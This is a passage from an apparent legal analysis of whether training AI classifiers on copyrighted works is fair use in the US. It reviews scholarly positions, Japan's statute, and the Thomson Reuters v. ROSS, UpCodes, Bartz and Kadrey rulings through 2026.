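In his comments to the US Patent and Trademark Office, *Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, Benjamin Sobel (2019) sorts AI by how it affects the market for the works it is trained on. He considers training clearly fair when a system draws its value from parts of a work that copyright doesn't protect. He doubts that existing decisions excuse uses he calls market-encroaching, which take in expression for a purpose that threatens the market for that expression. His example is software that learns from recorded songs to compose cheap background music, which could put composers out of work.

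Sobel puts classifiers firmly in the safe group, with face recognition as his main example. A developer may have copied thousands of news photographs without permission, but the software measures the geometry of the faces, which no photographer created. In a 2017 article, which he attached to the comments, he examined Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection taken from captioned news pictures. Its makers had cropped each picture tightly around the face and reduced the resolution, while most training sets keep much more of each picture. Sobel thought the cropping and lower resolution left so little of the photographers' expression that a court might find no infringement, and so no need for a fair use defense.

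A classifier could be harder to defend if its developer copied somebody else's existing database wholesale. A footnote warns that this may bring liability, even if collecting the same photographs oneself wouldn't. That distinction addresses the case of the rival with the 50,000 junctions, which Bracha's argument can't.

The next danger is a classifier that gets its value from expression. Under Sobel's test, machine learning is expressive if the model trains on the expressive aspects of works and does so for an expressive purpose. A beauty grader meets the first condition but probably not the second, since a score of 8.1 isn't expression that anybody would buy in place of a photograph. Using the scores to steer an image generator would make the grader part of a market-encroaching system.

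A harder question is whether a classifier can encroach on a market by taking only facts. Suppose a developer trains an app on a publisher's field guide to birds, and the app names any bird a user photographs. Many users would stop buying the guide. Under Sobel's definition the app doesn't encroach, because the developer took only information about birds, but he points out that the courts are less clear. In the Google Books decision, Judge Leval said that only harm to the protected parts of a book counts, yet he approved of Google's decision to show no snippets from dictionaries and cookbooks, where a few lines might be all a reader needs. Sobel asks why that should have mattered if copyright doesn't protect facts. In a suit over the bird app, the publisher and the developer could both quote Leval's opinion.

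Sobel is fairly sympathetic to the idea of a market for training licences, and notes that platforms already obtain such licences through their terms of service in return for free use of the site. But he denies that such a market helps photographers against face recognition. A tagged photograph is useful to the developer because it matches a name with a face, and copyright gives nobody the right to sell that match. In a later chapter, Sobel concludes that copyright can regulate only uses that encroach on the market for the copied works, and that many of the most socially harmful uses do not. He agrees with Lemley and Casey that people who object to face recognition need a law other than copyright.

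### Better data, new technology

Amanda Levendowski defends training on copyrighted works because she thinks the alternative is worse data. In *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem* (2018), she argues that developers who fear copyright claims turn to material that is easy to get and legally safe but often skewed. One example is the Enron emails, which a US regulator released while investigating the company. Researchers have trained software on them for years because nobody is likely to sue, although the people who wrote them all worked for one Texas energy company with a notoriously dishonest culture. Old books whose copyright has expired carry the prejudices of their time, and few of their authors were women or members of minorities. Wikipedia is also free to copy, but most of its volunteer editors are men.

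Her argument applies to classifiers at least as well as to generators. A filter that learned from Enron's emails what normal office email looks like might make strange mistakes elsewhere, and no one would notice, because users see only the result. Even Sobel, who doubts that fair use covers much generative training, warns that models trained only on freely licensed data may reproduce the biases in those data.

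Still, fear of lawsuits is only one explanation for the popularity of the Enron emails, which were also free and already collected in one place. Fair use would let developers copy better data but wouldn't require them to. Bracha, citing Levendowski, calls wide access necessary but not sufficient for reducing bias. In a lawsuit, the bias argument would most help a developer who had built a balanced collection and could show that licensed pictures wouldn't have provided one.

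Edward Lee also argues from public benefit in *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, where he says the further purpose of training is to create new technology. The Constitution lets Congress grant copyrights and patents "to promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts". Lee takes this to mean that technological progress matters as much as creative progress, so courts should weigh both when deciding whether a use is fair. He also rejects the Copyright Office's suggestion that a flood of new AI-made works of the same kind can count as market harm even if none of them copies the plaintiff's work. That dispute doesn't affect classifiers, which don't make such works.

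Lee's reason would also have covered Texaco's chemist, who was working on new technology when he photocopied journal articles. A judge who accepted technological progress as a sufficient purpose would have to explain why laboratories still pay for journals. Technological progress is reasonable as one consideration among several, and it would carry more weight for a tumour detector than for a program that predicts which adverts people click on.

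### What do the sceptics say?

Robert Brauneis (2024), in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines*, starts from the fact that human authors learn mostly from works that someone has paid for. They buy books or concert tickets, sit through adverts, or borrow from a library that bought its copy. Copyright law gives people many ways to learn cheaply, but it has never excused all copying for the sake of learning. Brauneis asks why the developer of a generative model should get an exemption that a novelist doesn't.

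The usual argument for fair use is that the machine's use is non-expressive, and Brauneis replies that people use "expression" in three senses. Constitutive expression is, roughly, the choice and arrangement of words, notes or shapes that make up a work. A generative model learns from those choices, so its use is expressive in this sense. Actionable expression is copying that an owner can sue over, as when a new work is substantially similar to an old one. A model whose output resembles no particular work doesn't use expression in this sense, but neither does a novelist who learned from other novels, so the argument would excuse all human learning too. Felt expression is the reaction a work produces in somebody who can enjoy it, and only this sense separates machines from people.

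Brauneis thinks that difference should have no legal effect. He argues that every work has an educational purpose, because copyright protects works for what they teach as well as for the pleasure they give. Using a work to teach a machine to write is therefore not a wholly different purpose. He also doubts that training is equivalent to reading, because a machine isn't subject to the limits on how much a person can read.

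Brauneis's argument seriously challenges Sag and Bracha, who both rely on the absence of a human audience. How much of it applies to classifiers depends on the classifier. A stop-sign detector makes little use even of constitutive expression, since the features that predict its label are the colour and shape of the sign, and it isn't learning to do what photographers do. A beauty grader does learn from constitutive expression, so its developer would need a stronger defence than that machines have no feelings. The bird app is harder still to defend, because a field guide exists to teach people to recognise birds, and a beginner who wanted to learn from it would have to buy or borrow it. Brauneis notes that Lemley and Casey write as much about predictive AI as about generative AI, and he limits his own argument to the generative kind.

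Jacqueline Charlesworth, who argued in 2025 that language models store the works they were trained on, also denies that the search and indexing decisions cover such training. The judges who approved copying for search were not asked about generative models. A search engine copies books to help people find them and returns information about the books, but in her account a generative model continues to exploit the content of the works to produce its own material.

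Most of this objection doesn't apply to a classifier, because a classifier never outputs anything like the works it learned from. One part does apply. A stop-sign detector provides no information about the photographs in its training set, so it isn't a reference tool for them as Google Books is for books, and a developer who cites that case has to admit the difference. The Turnitin case is the better precedent because Turnitin used archived essays to judge other people's work.

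### Japan's statute

Japan has put a similar principle into law. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019, allows people to use a work where the intention is "not to enjoy the thoughts or emotion expressed in the work", in a translation by two Japanese lawyers quoted by Sobel. The article specifically mentions data analysis and also covers computer processing in which nobody perceives the expression. Training a stop-sign detector or a spam filter fits easily. According to *AI and Copyright Law*, 2024 guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs excludes some uses meant to let people enjoy the expression, such as adjusting a model so that it will output a particular work. The exception also doesn't apply where the use would unreasonably harm the owner's interests, which could protect a company that sells a database for training. A Japanese developer therefore knows much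 more in advance about whether training is legal than an American one, who can be certain only after a court has weighed the four factors.

### The positions side by side

| Scholar | Main reason | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Sag | Copyright covers only the communication of expression to the public | Fair, unless people see the training works |
| Grimmelmann | Courts ignore reading by robots | Fair under the decisions so far, but the rule has bad incentives |
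| Bracha | A copy that nobody experiences involves no protected subject matter | No infringement, so no need for fair use |
| Sobel | Only uses that threaten the market for the expression are doubtful | Fair, though copying an existing database is risky |
| Levendowski | Fear of lawsuits pushes developers towards biased data | Fair, and better for it |
| Lee | Creating new technology is a purpose of its own | Fair in nearly every case |
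| Brauneis | People pay to learn, and machines deserve no special exemption | Not his target; a problem mainly for those that learn from expression or from teaching materials |
| Charlesworth | Search and indexing cases don't cover training | Mostly unaffected, because the output is a label |

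## Why did ROSS lose, although its system generated nothing?

ROSS Intelligence lost its fair use defence before a trial judge in Delaware in 2025 and again in the Third Circuit in 2026. The older decisions gave it little support because it competed with the company whose work it copied. The defence still seemed plausible because ROSS's search engine wrote nothing and showed users only public court opinions. The reasons it failed matter here because a classifier did the engine's central job.

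### How the engine learned what was relevant

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, an online service that lawyers use to find judicial opinions. At the top of an opinion, Westlaw shows headnotes, which are short summaries of its points of law, each linked to the passage it summarizes. According to the Third Circuit, the company tells its editors to keep a headnote to 800 characters where possible, to generally follow the court's own language, and to write something that makes sense to a reader who doesn't have the opinion. Westlaw also sorts opinions by topic, using an index called the Key Number System. Anyone may copy the opinions, but Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes and the index.

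Three computer science students at the University of Toronto came up with ROSS at an IBM competition for users of its Watson system. The engine would search about ten million opinions for passages that answered a lawyer's plain-language question. ROSS first tried to buy a licence. Thomson Reuters refused because it thought the tool would compete with Westlaw, according to *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), a commentary by Authors Alliance, a non-profit that represents authors who favour wide access to their work.

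ROSS then hired a legal-services company, LegalEase Solutions, which wrote about 25,000 memos with the help of a subcontractor. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions. The drafters labelled a passage "great" if it answered the question completely, "good" if it mostly did, "topical" if it somewhat did, and "irrelevant" if it didn't at all. Every memo had to include at least one passage of each kind.

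In an invented example, the question is whether a tenant may stop paying rent if the landlord won't repair the heating. A great passage would come from an opinion that decides exactly this question. A good one might be about tenants' right to withhold rent when a flat becomes uninhabitable, without mentioning heating. A topical one might be about the landlord's general duty to make repairs, and an irrelevant one about the sale of a horse.

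Each training example was a question paired with one passage, labeled with the drafter's grade. With four to six passages per memo, ROSS had between 100,000 and 150,000 examples. A model trained on them can grade passages for questions it has never seen. ROSS therefore used the memos to train a classifier with four categories, which could also be called a scoring model because the categories run from best to worst. A spam filter is trained in the same way, except that its input is a single text rather than a question and a passage.

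LegalEase told its lawyers not to copy headnotes directly, as Authors Alliance notes, but thousands of the questions came from headnotes. The court quoted testimony that the headnotes gave the drafters "an easy way" to frame questions.

Westlaw's work also supplied the top label in many cases, because the passage that a drafter marked "great" was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Many of ROSS's labels therefore recorded what Westlaw's editors thought a passage stood for, whereas a stop-sign detector's labels record something any passer-by can see. The courts ruled on the wording of the headnotes, not on the links, but the links help explain why the judges saw ROSS as a competitor profiting from Westlaw's work.

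ROSS also began building a classifier in the ordinary sense. According to the District of Delaware's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2023), LegalEase sent ROSS a list of 91 legal topics from the Key Number System. ROSS admitted that it "considered" them when drawing up 38 topics for an experimental "Classifier Project", which it later abandoned. The appeal did not clarify anything about that project, because ROSS did not dispute in its briefs that the Key Number System was original.

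### One judge, two answers

Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020, and ROSS closed the following year because of the cost of the lawsuit. The trial judge was Stephanos Bibas, a Third Circuit judge filling in at the district court. In 2023 he left the question of fair use to a jury.

He reasoned that the answer depended on what the model had done with the headnotes, which is close to the question Lemley and Casey would ask. The copying would resemble the copying in the Sega case if the model had only analyzed patterns in the headnotes' language to learn how to find passages from opinions, but not if it had used their text to reproduce the editors' drafting. On that view, a jury would have had to hear evidence about how the trained model worked internally.

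No jury decided whether ROSS's copying was fair use. Bibas halted the trial, invited both sides to argue the matter again, and reversed himself on 11 February 2025. Bibas (2025), in *Memorandum Opinion*, begins by acknowledging that "a wise man knows when he is wrong". He granted Thomson Reuters summary judgment on most of its copying claim and on fair use, meaning that he saw nothing for a jury to decide on those issues.

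ROSS's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes for which the memo question closely resembled the headnote and differed significantly from the opinion. Bibas compared the question, headnote and opinion in each case, and concluded that for 2,243 of the headnotes no reasonable juror could deny that the drafter had copied the headnote. If each memo used one headnote, about 9 per cent of the memos used a copied one.

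Bibas found that the first fair use factor favored Thomson Reuters because ROSS had used the headnotes as data to build a legal research tool that competed with Westlaw. He no longer considered what the model had learned in his fair use analysis. He found that the second and third factors favored ROSS, but that the fourth, to which he gave the most weight, favored Thomson Reuters. *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, notes his warning that the case involved only non-generative AI.

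Parties normally have to wait until a case is over to appeal. In its petition for an early appeal, ROSS Intelligence (2025) argued that judges could reasonably disagree about whether the headnotes were original and whether the use was fair. The argument about fair use had support, because the same judge had ruled both ways on it. The Third Circuit accepted the appeal in June 2025 (Speight, 2025).

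Outsiders treated the case as a test for the whole industry. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, a docket page on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, lists ten outside briefs for ROSS and twelve for Thomson Reuters. Digital-rights groups, library associations and technology companies supported ROSS. Film studios, record labels and publishers supported Thomson Reuters, as did RELX, which owns Westlaw's chief rival, LexisNexis.

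### Could anyone own the headnotes?

ROSS first argued that the headnotes could not be copyrighted, because a headnote restates what a judge decided, often in the judge's words, and nobody owns the law. The Third Circuit rejected this argument for these 2,243 headnotes. An editor had to decide which points in an opinion mattered and how to word them, and copyright requires only a little creativity. Bibas had compared the editor to a sculptor, who makes something by choosing what to cut from the marble.

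Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court was wrong about merger, the rule for ideas that can be expressed in only a few ways. The objection has some force, because an editor who must be accurate, follow the court's language and stay within 800 characters can't have many ways to state that a contract for land must be in writing.

But the 2,243 headnotes are a poor test of that argument, because Bibas chose them for being unlike the opinions they summarised. If an editor worded a point differently from the judge, there were at least two ways to word it. Headnotes that copy a judge's sentence word for word are a harder case. Bibas would have protected even those, but according to Brinsa, the Third Circuit left the question open because none of the 2,243 was a verbatim copy.

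Most developers of classifiers can't use this defence anyway, since photographs and essays are plainly original enough. They have to win on fair use.

### What was the copying for?

ROSS and the appeals court compared different things when judging how transformative ROSS's use was. ROSS told the court that its use was "spectacularly transformative", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Urges 3rd Cir. to Reverse First AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025). Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves, who wrote for the court, called it "minimally transformative, at best".

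ROSS argued that it used headnotes differently from Westlaw. Lawyers read them on Westlaw, while ROSS's software converted them into data for a model and its customers never saw them. Kang (2025), in *Amicus Brief of Abraham Kang in Supp of ROSS*, contrasted training an AI to understand legal language with giving people summaries to read. The judge accepted that this "arguably" made a slight difference, but then noted that Westlaw uses headnotes to help researchers find relevant law and ROSS used them to build a tool for the same purpose.

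Nearly everything else in the ruling follows from that choice, which Warhol's focus on the particular use also supports. The choice is hard to reconcile with Edward Lee's view that developing new AI is itself a further purpose.

Learning doesn't count in ROSS's favor by itself either. Under the test in Lemley and Casey's *Fair Learning*, the question would have been what ROSS wanted from the headnotes. ROSS wanted clear questions about points of law, and any competent phrasing would have done, so it had no special interest in the editors' prose. But it took that prose because the editors had already phrased the points well. Even under this test, ROSS might have won the first factor and lost the case on the fourth.

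ROSS relied on two groups of older decisions. Google Books was the leading one on search, and Brinsa explains how the court distinguished it. Google's search tool served a different purpose from reading a book, and a search could even lead someone to buy the book. ROSS, by contrast, hoped lawyers would leave Westlaw.

In the software cases from Sega to Google v. Oracle, courts allowed copying that programmers needed to reach functional elements or to make programs work together. ROSS did not need to copy the headnotes, because its contractors could have written every question from ten million free opinions. They used headnotes because that was quicker, and the court rejected that justification: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

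Copyright owners will quote that sentence against developers of classifiers, many of whom also copy because it is easier than making their own examples. The maker of a stop-sign detector, for instance, could send out a van with a camera instead of copying photographs. The sentence is less damaging than it sounds on its own, because after Warhol a defendant mainly needs a reason for copying a particular work when the defendant's purpose is close to the original's, as ROSS's was. A detector that tells a car to brake has a purpose far from any photographer's, so its maker shouldn't have to show that no other pictures would have served. A careful developer would still keep a record of why its own van wouldn't have been enough.

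Five copyright professors, including Tushnet and Matthew Sag, filed a brief arguing that training is fair use (Tushnet, 2025, *A couple of Third Circuit amicus briefs*). Sag had already complained in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (Sag, 2025) that Bibas failed to engage with the decisions on plagiarism detection, library digitisation and book search. His criticism was fair, because nobody read the copies in those cases either.

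The Turnitin and HathiTrust precedents may not have saved ROSS, because those services did a different job from the essays and books they copied. ROSS would have had to persuade the court that the absence of a human reader was enough without a difference in purpose. Sag believes it is enough, or very nearly enough, but the Third Circuit does not.

### A very small part of Westlaw

The second factor, the nature of the copied work, slightly favored ROSS because the headnotes were published and largely factual. A group of newer legal-research companies had argued in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025) that Bibas gave this factor too little weight, but the appeals court evidently gave it little weight too.

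ROSS had a better chance on the third factor. It said it had taken only 0.08 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That is about 22,400, ten times the 2,243 held to have been copied, so the figure seems to cover every headnote ROSS was accused of using. The 2,243 are about 0.008 per cent. Bibas had given ROSS this factor in 2025 for a different reason. He considered how much of the work reached the public, and the public never saw the headnotes.

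The Third Circuit disagreed. According to Brinsa, the court asked whether ROSS had taken more than it needed, and concluded that it needed no headnotes because it had no transformative purpose and could have used the opinions instead. The court also treated each headnote as a complete work, so ROSS had copied many whole works even though it took only a small share of Westlaw.

| Factor | Bibas, February 2025 | Third Circuit, September 2026 |
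|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | ROSS | Slightly ROSS |
| Amount taken | ROSS | Thomson Reuters |
| Effect on the market | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters |

The change in the third row weakens the argument that a developer can win this factor by keeping its copies hidden, whatever their purpose. Nothing from the headnotes reached ROSS's users, but the appeals court still counted the amount copied against ROSS, because how much a developer needs depends on what it is building. The maker of a stop-sign detector has a much stronger position, since it can explain why it used the whole picture.

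### Customers who switched

ROSS ran advertisements comparing its platform with Westlaw and set prices "in line with" Westlaw's. Its executives hoped the platform would replace Westlaw, and some law firms did switch. *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) reports that the judges spent much of the June 2026 argument on this competition. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reports that ROSS's lawyer conceded that "at some level" the two products were the same to a user. That concession more or less lost ROSS the fourth fair use factor, which concerns harm to the market for the original work.

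The best argument left for ROSS is that, although it competed with Westlaw, it did so with its search engine rather than with Westlaw's headnotes. Lawyers used ROSS because its engine understood plain questions, and the passages it returned were in the public domain. ROSS did not supply the headnotes, so no firm could have cancelled Westlaw to get them from ROSS instead. Kang's brief objected that Bibas had stretched copyright from expression to "functional capabilities", and the Sega and HathiTrust decisions support that objection.

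Headnotes are unusual, however, because people read them only to find the right passage in an opinion. An engine that delivers that passage directly gives them less reason to look at a headnote. On this view, ROSS's answers replaced the headnotes without containing any of their words. That argument seems persuasive for headnotes and for a field guide to birds, but it would be absurd for a photograph of a street corner.

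Neither side could easily say how much the copied headnotes contributed to ROSS's success. Fewer than one in ten memos drew on them, and the contractors might have written equally good questions from scratch. But ROSS had the burden of proof. The possibility of writing the questions from scratch also counted against ROSS when Bibas considered the public's interest in better access to the law. He wrote, in effect, that ROSS could have made for itself anything Thomson Reuters had made.

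The parties also disputed a second market, the sale of headnotes as training data. Bibas held in 2025 that harm to a potential market of that kind was enough, whether or not Thomson Reuters had ever sold into it. Thomson Reuters pressed the point on appeal, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*. Fifteen law professors supported it in *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors* (Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues, 2025), defending the claim against the charge of circularity. Robert Brauneis had limited his own article to generative models, so his signature suggests he thinks such claims can also reach a competitor's search engine.

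The facts are odd for a licensing argument, because ROSS asked for a licence and Thomson Reuters refused in order to protect Westlaw. Thomson Reuters was also using the headnotes itself to train an AI search function called WestSearch Plus. The harm was therefore more about losing an advantage over a rival than losing a licence fee.

According to Brinsa, the Third Circuit found that the fourth factor favoured Thomson Reuters because ROSS was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. That ground is enough by itself, whatever a training licence might have been worth. A photo agency suing the maker of a stop-sign detector couldn't use it, since no customer would choose the detector in place of a photograph. The agency would have to base its case on licence fees alone. Bibas's 2025 reasoning is more useful to quote on that point, though a trial judge's ruling binds no other court.

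### The building-code case that both sides quoted

Five months before it ruled against ROSS, the Third Circuit ruled for a company that had copied far more openly. ASTM is a private organisation that writes technical standards, which governments sometimes make part of their building codes. UpCodes reproduced the ASTM standards in full on its online research platform, where people can search those codes. On 7 April 2026, in *ASTM v. UpCodes*, the court held that this was probably fair use. The copying was word for word, but it served the distinct purpose of telling people "only what the law is", as quoted in Sterne Kessler's account.

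ROSS and Thomson Reuters both filed extra briefs on the UpCodes case in May. The Third Circuit's *Transcript from the audio recording of the oral argument* (2026) shows that ROSS also opened with the case at the argument. ROSS had reason to rely on it, since both companies were helping people find the law, and UpCodes won even though it gave the public complete copies, while ROSS gave the public none.

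UpCodes's copying differed from ROSS's in purpose. ASTM writes standards to tell an industry how to test and build things, and UpCodes republished them to tell people what the law required. Westlaw and ROSS were both in the business of finding law. Builders also have to read the standard itself because the code makes it binding, whereas a headnote isn't binding and lawyers can read the opinion instead.

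The cases also differed in their evidence of market harm. Reed Smith's *When Standards Become Law, Fair Use Kicks In*, another law firm's account, says that the court thought some lost sales likely. But ASTM couldn't show how many subscriptions it had lost, or how much of its income came from the older versions that the codes tend to adopt. After weighing the public benefit, the court found the fourth factor about even, leaning slightly toward UpCodes. Before the ROSS ruling, Sterne Kessler's lawyers called this precedent a potential "double-edged sword" for ROSS, because Thomson Reuters seemed to have the proof of harm that ASTM lacked.

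For the developer of a classifier, *UpCodes* may matter as much as the ROSS decision. It comes from the same court in the same year, and it shows that a copier with a distinct purpose can keep the fair use defence even if the copying probably reduces the owner's sales somewhat. But the court decided only what was likely, and it gave considerable weight to citizens being able to read the rules they live under, which is a different public benefit from the one a stop-sign detector offers.

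### Reactions and the next court

Judging by its headline, Authors Alliance thought the September ruling did "a disservice to fair use". Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, welcomed it for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. That title goes further than the case did, because the judges stressed that this wasn't a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Law360 also reported that copyright lawyers expected others to test the reasoning in pending AI lawsuits almost immediately.

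Madigan still has a case. If a system that generates nothing can lose because it competes with the plaintiff's product, a system that produces articles or pictures is harder to defend. But that doesn't mean ordinary classifiers are likely to lose, because ROSS lost for competing in the plaintiff's market, and most classifiers are not in the same market as the works they are trained on.

Sag hasn't changed his position either. A month after the ruling, he offered a brief in support of neither party to the New York court hearing the copyright cases against OpenAI. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) restates his principle for language models, with an exception for copying that does significant harm to the market. ROSS could lose under that exception. The brief's table of authorities shows that he cites the ROSS ruling on only one page, in a part about whether a developer had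 lawful access to the works, not in his discussion of purpose.

Brinsa reports that the court described in a footnote how ROSS tried to get access to Westlaw with the credentials of a law firm that had invested in it, after learning that this would break Westlaw's terms. One employee posed as a solo practitioner to ask about an account, and another used a student account without revealing who employed him. The court said these facts would count against ROSS if good faith still mattered to fair use, but its result did not depend on them.

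ROSS said within days that it would go to the Supreme Court, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026). It first asked the full Third Circuit to reconsider, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on 2 December 2026, and ROSS's lawyers still plan to petition the Supreme Court, according to Faisal's *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (2026).

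The ordinary deadline for asking the Supreme Court to hear the case is 90 days from the refusal, which falls on 2 March 2027, though a justice can extend it. The Court takes few cases and often prefers to wait until the lower courts have finished with one, which they haven't here, since Bibas granted only partial summary judgment. But the justices may like that this dispute is small and well defined, with a counted set of copied texts and no arguments about what a chatbot might say.

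### Whom the ruling binds

Federal trial judges in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands now have to follow the decision, as do later panels of the Third Circuit. Judges in California and New York, where most of the large AI lawsuits are, can choose whether to follow it.

Judges bound by the ruling can no longer accept that copying for training is fair simply because the copies stay inside the company and the model generates no text, since ROSS lost even though both were true of its system. They must also consider the purpose of the finished system, and they can't accept convenience as a justification when a developer copies a competitor's material to offer the same service. A company that copies a rival's labelled collection to train a competing classifier should expect to lose in those four places, and its lawyers will struggle to distinguish its case from ROSS's.

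Outsourcing the labeling is unlikely to help a developer. ROSS's contractors did the copying, and on appeal ROSS didn't dispute that their acts counted as its own. The Third Circuit therefore didn't have to decide when a developer is responsible for what its annotators do, but the concession suggests that ROSS's lawyers thought they had a weak argument on that point.

The decision doesn't settle whether training a classifier is fair use when the classifier doesn't compete with the owner of its training data. The reasoning tends to favor the developer, because ROSS resembled Westlaw in ways that a stop-sign detector doesn't resemble a photograph. But this is an inference from a case that a developer lost, and no appeals court has yet held that training such a classifier is fair. A photographer could fairly object that the judges weren't considering cases like hers.

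The court did not have to decide whether a lost training fee would be enough to defeat fair use if the developer took no customers from the copyright owner. It also did not have to decide whether the trained model was itself a copy of the headnotes, because the copies at issue were in the memos.

ROSS may be hardest to apply when copyright owners enter the developer's market. Thomson Reuters had its own AI search function, and training it was one purpose of the headnotes. Suppose a stock-photo agency starts selling a road-sign detector trained on its own pictures. A developer who copied those pictures to train a rival detector would now be competing with the agency, although no photographer took them to train anything. A judge who considered why people make and buy the photographs would probably still find that the developer used them for a different purpose, but one who considered the agency's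 new use of them might treat the case like ROSS.

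## What do the rulings on generative models imply for classifiers?

ROSS lost because it competed with Westlaw, and no appeals court has ruled on a classifier that doesn't compete with the copyright owner. The closest guidance comes from two trial judges in San Francisco, who ruled in June 2025 on whether companies could train chatbots on copyrighted books. Their rulings don't bind other judges. Both found the training fair on the evidence before them, and most of their reasons apply more strongly to a model that only classifies. They disagreed about the harm chatbots do to authors.

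Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by three authors against the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court issued the *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors over Meta's Llama language models.

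### Why both judges found training transformative

Alsup thought training a language model was much like people reading books, remembering them and drawing on them when they write. He reasoned that authors may charge for a copy but not for each time a reader recalls it, and he called the training transformative, "spectacularly so". Chhabria rejected the comparison because nobody reads a book by guessing a missing word, checking the answer and repeating this billions of times. He instead compared the purposes of the books and the model. People read the plaintiffs' books for entertainment or education, and they ask Llama to edit an email or translate a passage.

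A stop-sign detector passes Chhabria's test more easily than Llama did, because it can't write stories that people might read instead of buying a book. But both judges also counted it in the models' favor that they generate text, which a detector doesn't do. Chhabria wrote that Llama could "exponentially multiply creative expression" because anyone can write with it. Alsup declined to follow the 2025 trial ruling against ROSS partly because ROSS's system was "not generative AI". A photographer's lawyer could therefore argue that training is transformative only if the model helps people to create.

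Both opinions probably leave room for fair use by classifiers, even though classifiers generate no text. Alsup's main point about ROSS was that its tool, like Westlaw, found court opinions. He preferred a 2014 decision by Judge Jed Rakoff that let legal publishers copy lawyers' briefs into searchable databases, which also generated no text. Chhabria also relied on a 2025 appeals court opinion under which "a valuable service to the public" can justify copying, especially if the public never gets access to the copy. A detector that stops a car at a junction fits that description.

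### Memory and necessity

The plaintiffs in *Bartz* argued that Anthropic's models had memorised their books almost word for word. Alsup assumed this was true and still found the training to be fair use, because extra software stood between the model and its users and the plaintiffs did not claim that any infringing text had reached users. He wrote that if training required copies inside the model, those copies also served a transformative use.

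This helps a developer whose network has memorised a rare photograph. Alsup accepted much worse memorisation than anyone has shown in a large image classifier, and a classifier doesn't need a filter to stop it from reproducing pictures. But he assumed the memorisation without deciding what it meant for a published model.

The plaintiffs also argued that Anthropic could have trained without their books, for example by paying staff writers. Alsup accepted that as a fact, but held that the copying only had to be reasonably necessary. Training took billions of words, so using any one book was about as reasonable as using another. *Warhol* leaves every classifier developer with the question of why it had to copy the particular plaintiff's work, and Alsup's reasoning answers it. The Third Circuit was stricter with ROSS, but ROSS shared a purpose with Westlaw. The volume argument is also weaker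 for smaller training sets, so a developer who needs 50,000 street photographs can't make the argument Anthropic made about hundreds of thousands of books.

### Would it work on gibberish?

Meta argued that it had copied the books only to reach their functional elements, as Accolade had copied Sega's code. Chhabria disagreed because, by Meta's own account, a language model gathers statistics about word order, word frequency, grammar and syntax, and people express their ideas by choosing and ordering words. He distinguished Google Books because its search index only matches the letters someone types and would work just as well if the books were nonsense, while a language model needs coherent, well-written text.

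Taken literally, hardly any classifier passes this test, because a detector trained on random pixels would detect nothing. But Chhabria was concerned with whether the model needed high-quality expression. The stop-sign detector doesn't need it and the beauty grader does, so his test separates them the same way Lemley and Casey's does.

The spam filter is a hard case because Chhabria traced statistics such as its word counts to creative expression, although the Second Circuit let Google publish such counts. Chhabria seems to have been thinking about a model that learns to write, which is trained specifically to learn how words are arranged.

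Losing this argument does little harm to a developer's fair use defense. Chhabria considered it under the second factor, the nature of the work, which he said carries little weight overall, and Meta won even though he rejected the argument.

### Seven million pirated books

Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Alsup found the scanning fair because each digital copy replaced a purchased print copy. He treated the pirated books differently because Anthropic kept them as a permanent general library, including books it had decided never to train on again. He held that building this library was a separate use and was not transformative.

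The defendant in Chhabria's case had also downloaded works from pirate libraries. Chhabria thought the downloads were transformative because their final purpose, training, was transformative.

Anthropic settled the claims over the pirated books for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 titles. Bruni (2026), in *Training on Trial*, calls it one of the largest settlements in US copyright litigation. Alsup had already held that the training was fair, and the money settled claims over how Anthropic got the books and why it kept them. That makes the settlement a poor benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material, although Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, describes it as one and dates its approval to July 2026. At $3,000 a picture, a training set the size of ImageNet would cost $3.84 billion, but that figure doesn't measure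 what permission to train a classifier is worth.

### Why dilution stops at the classifier

Chhabria ruled for Meta reluctantly. In most cases, he wrote, training a generative model on protected works without permission will probably be illegal, because of a harm he called market dilution. With spy novels, the theory goes like this:

1. A developer copies spy novels to train a model.
2. The trained model can write spy novels.
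3. People use it to produce them in a fraction of the time an author needs.
4. They sell the results or give them away, and no single one is close enough to a copied novel to infringe.
5. Readers have limited money and attention, so some of them buy fewer novels by people. Little-known authors suffer most, because fans of a famous author want that author.
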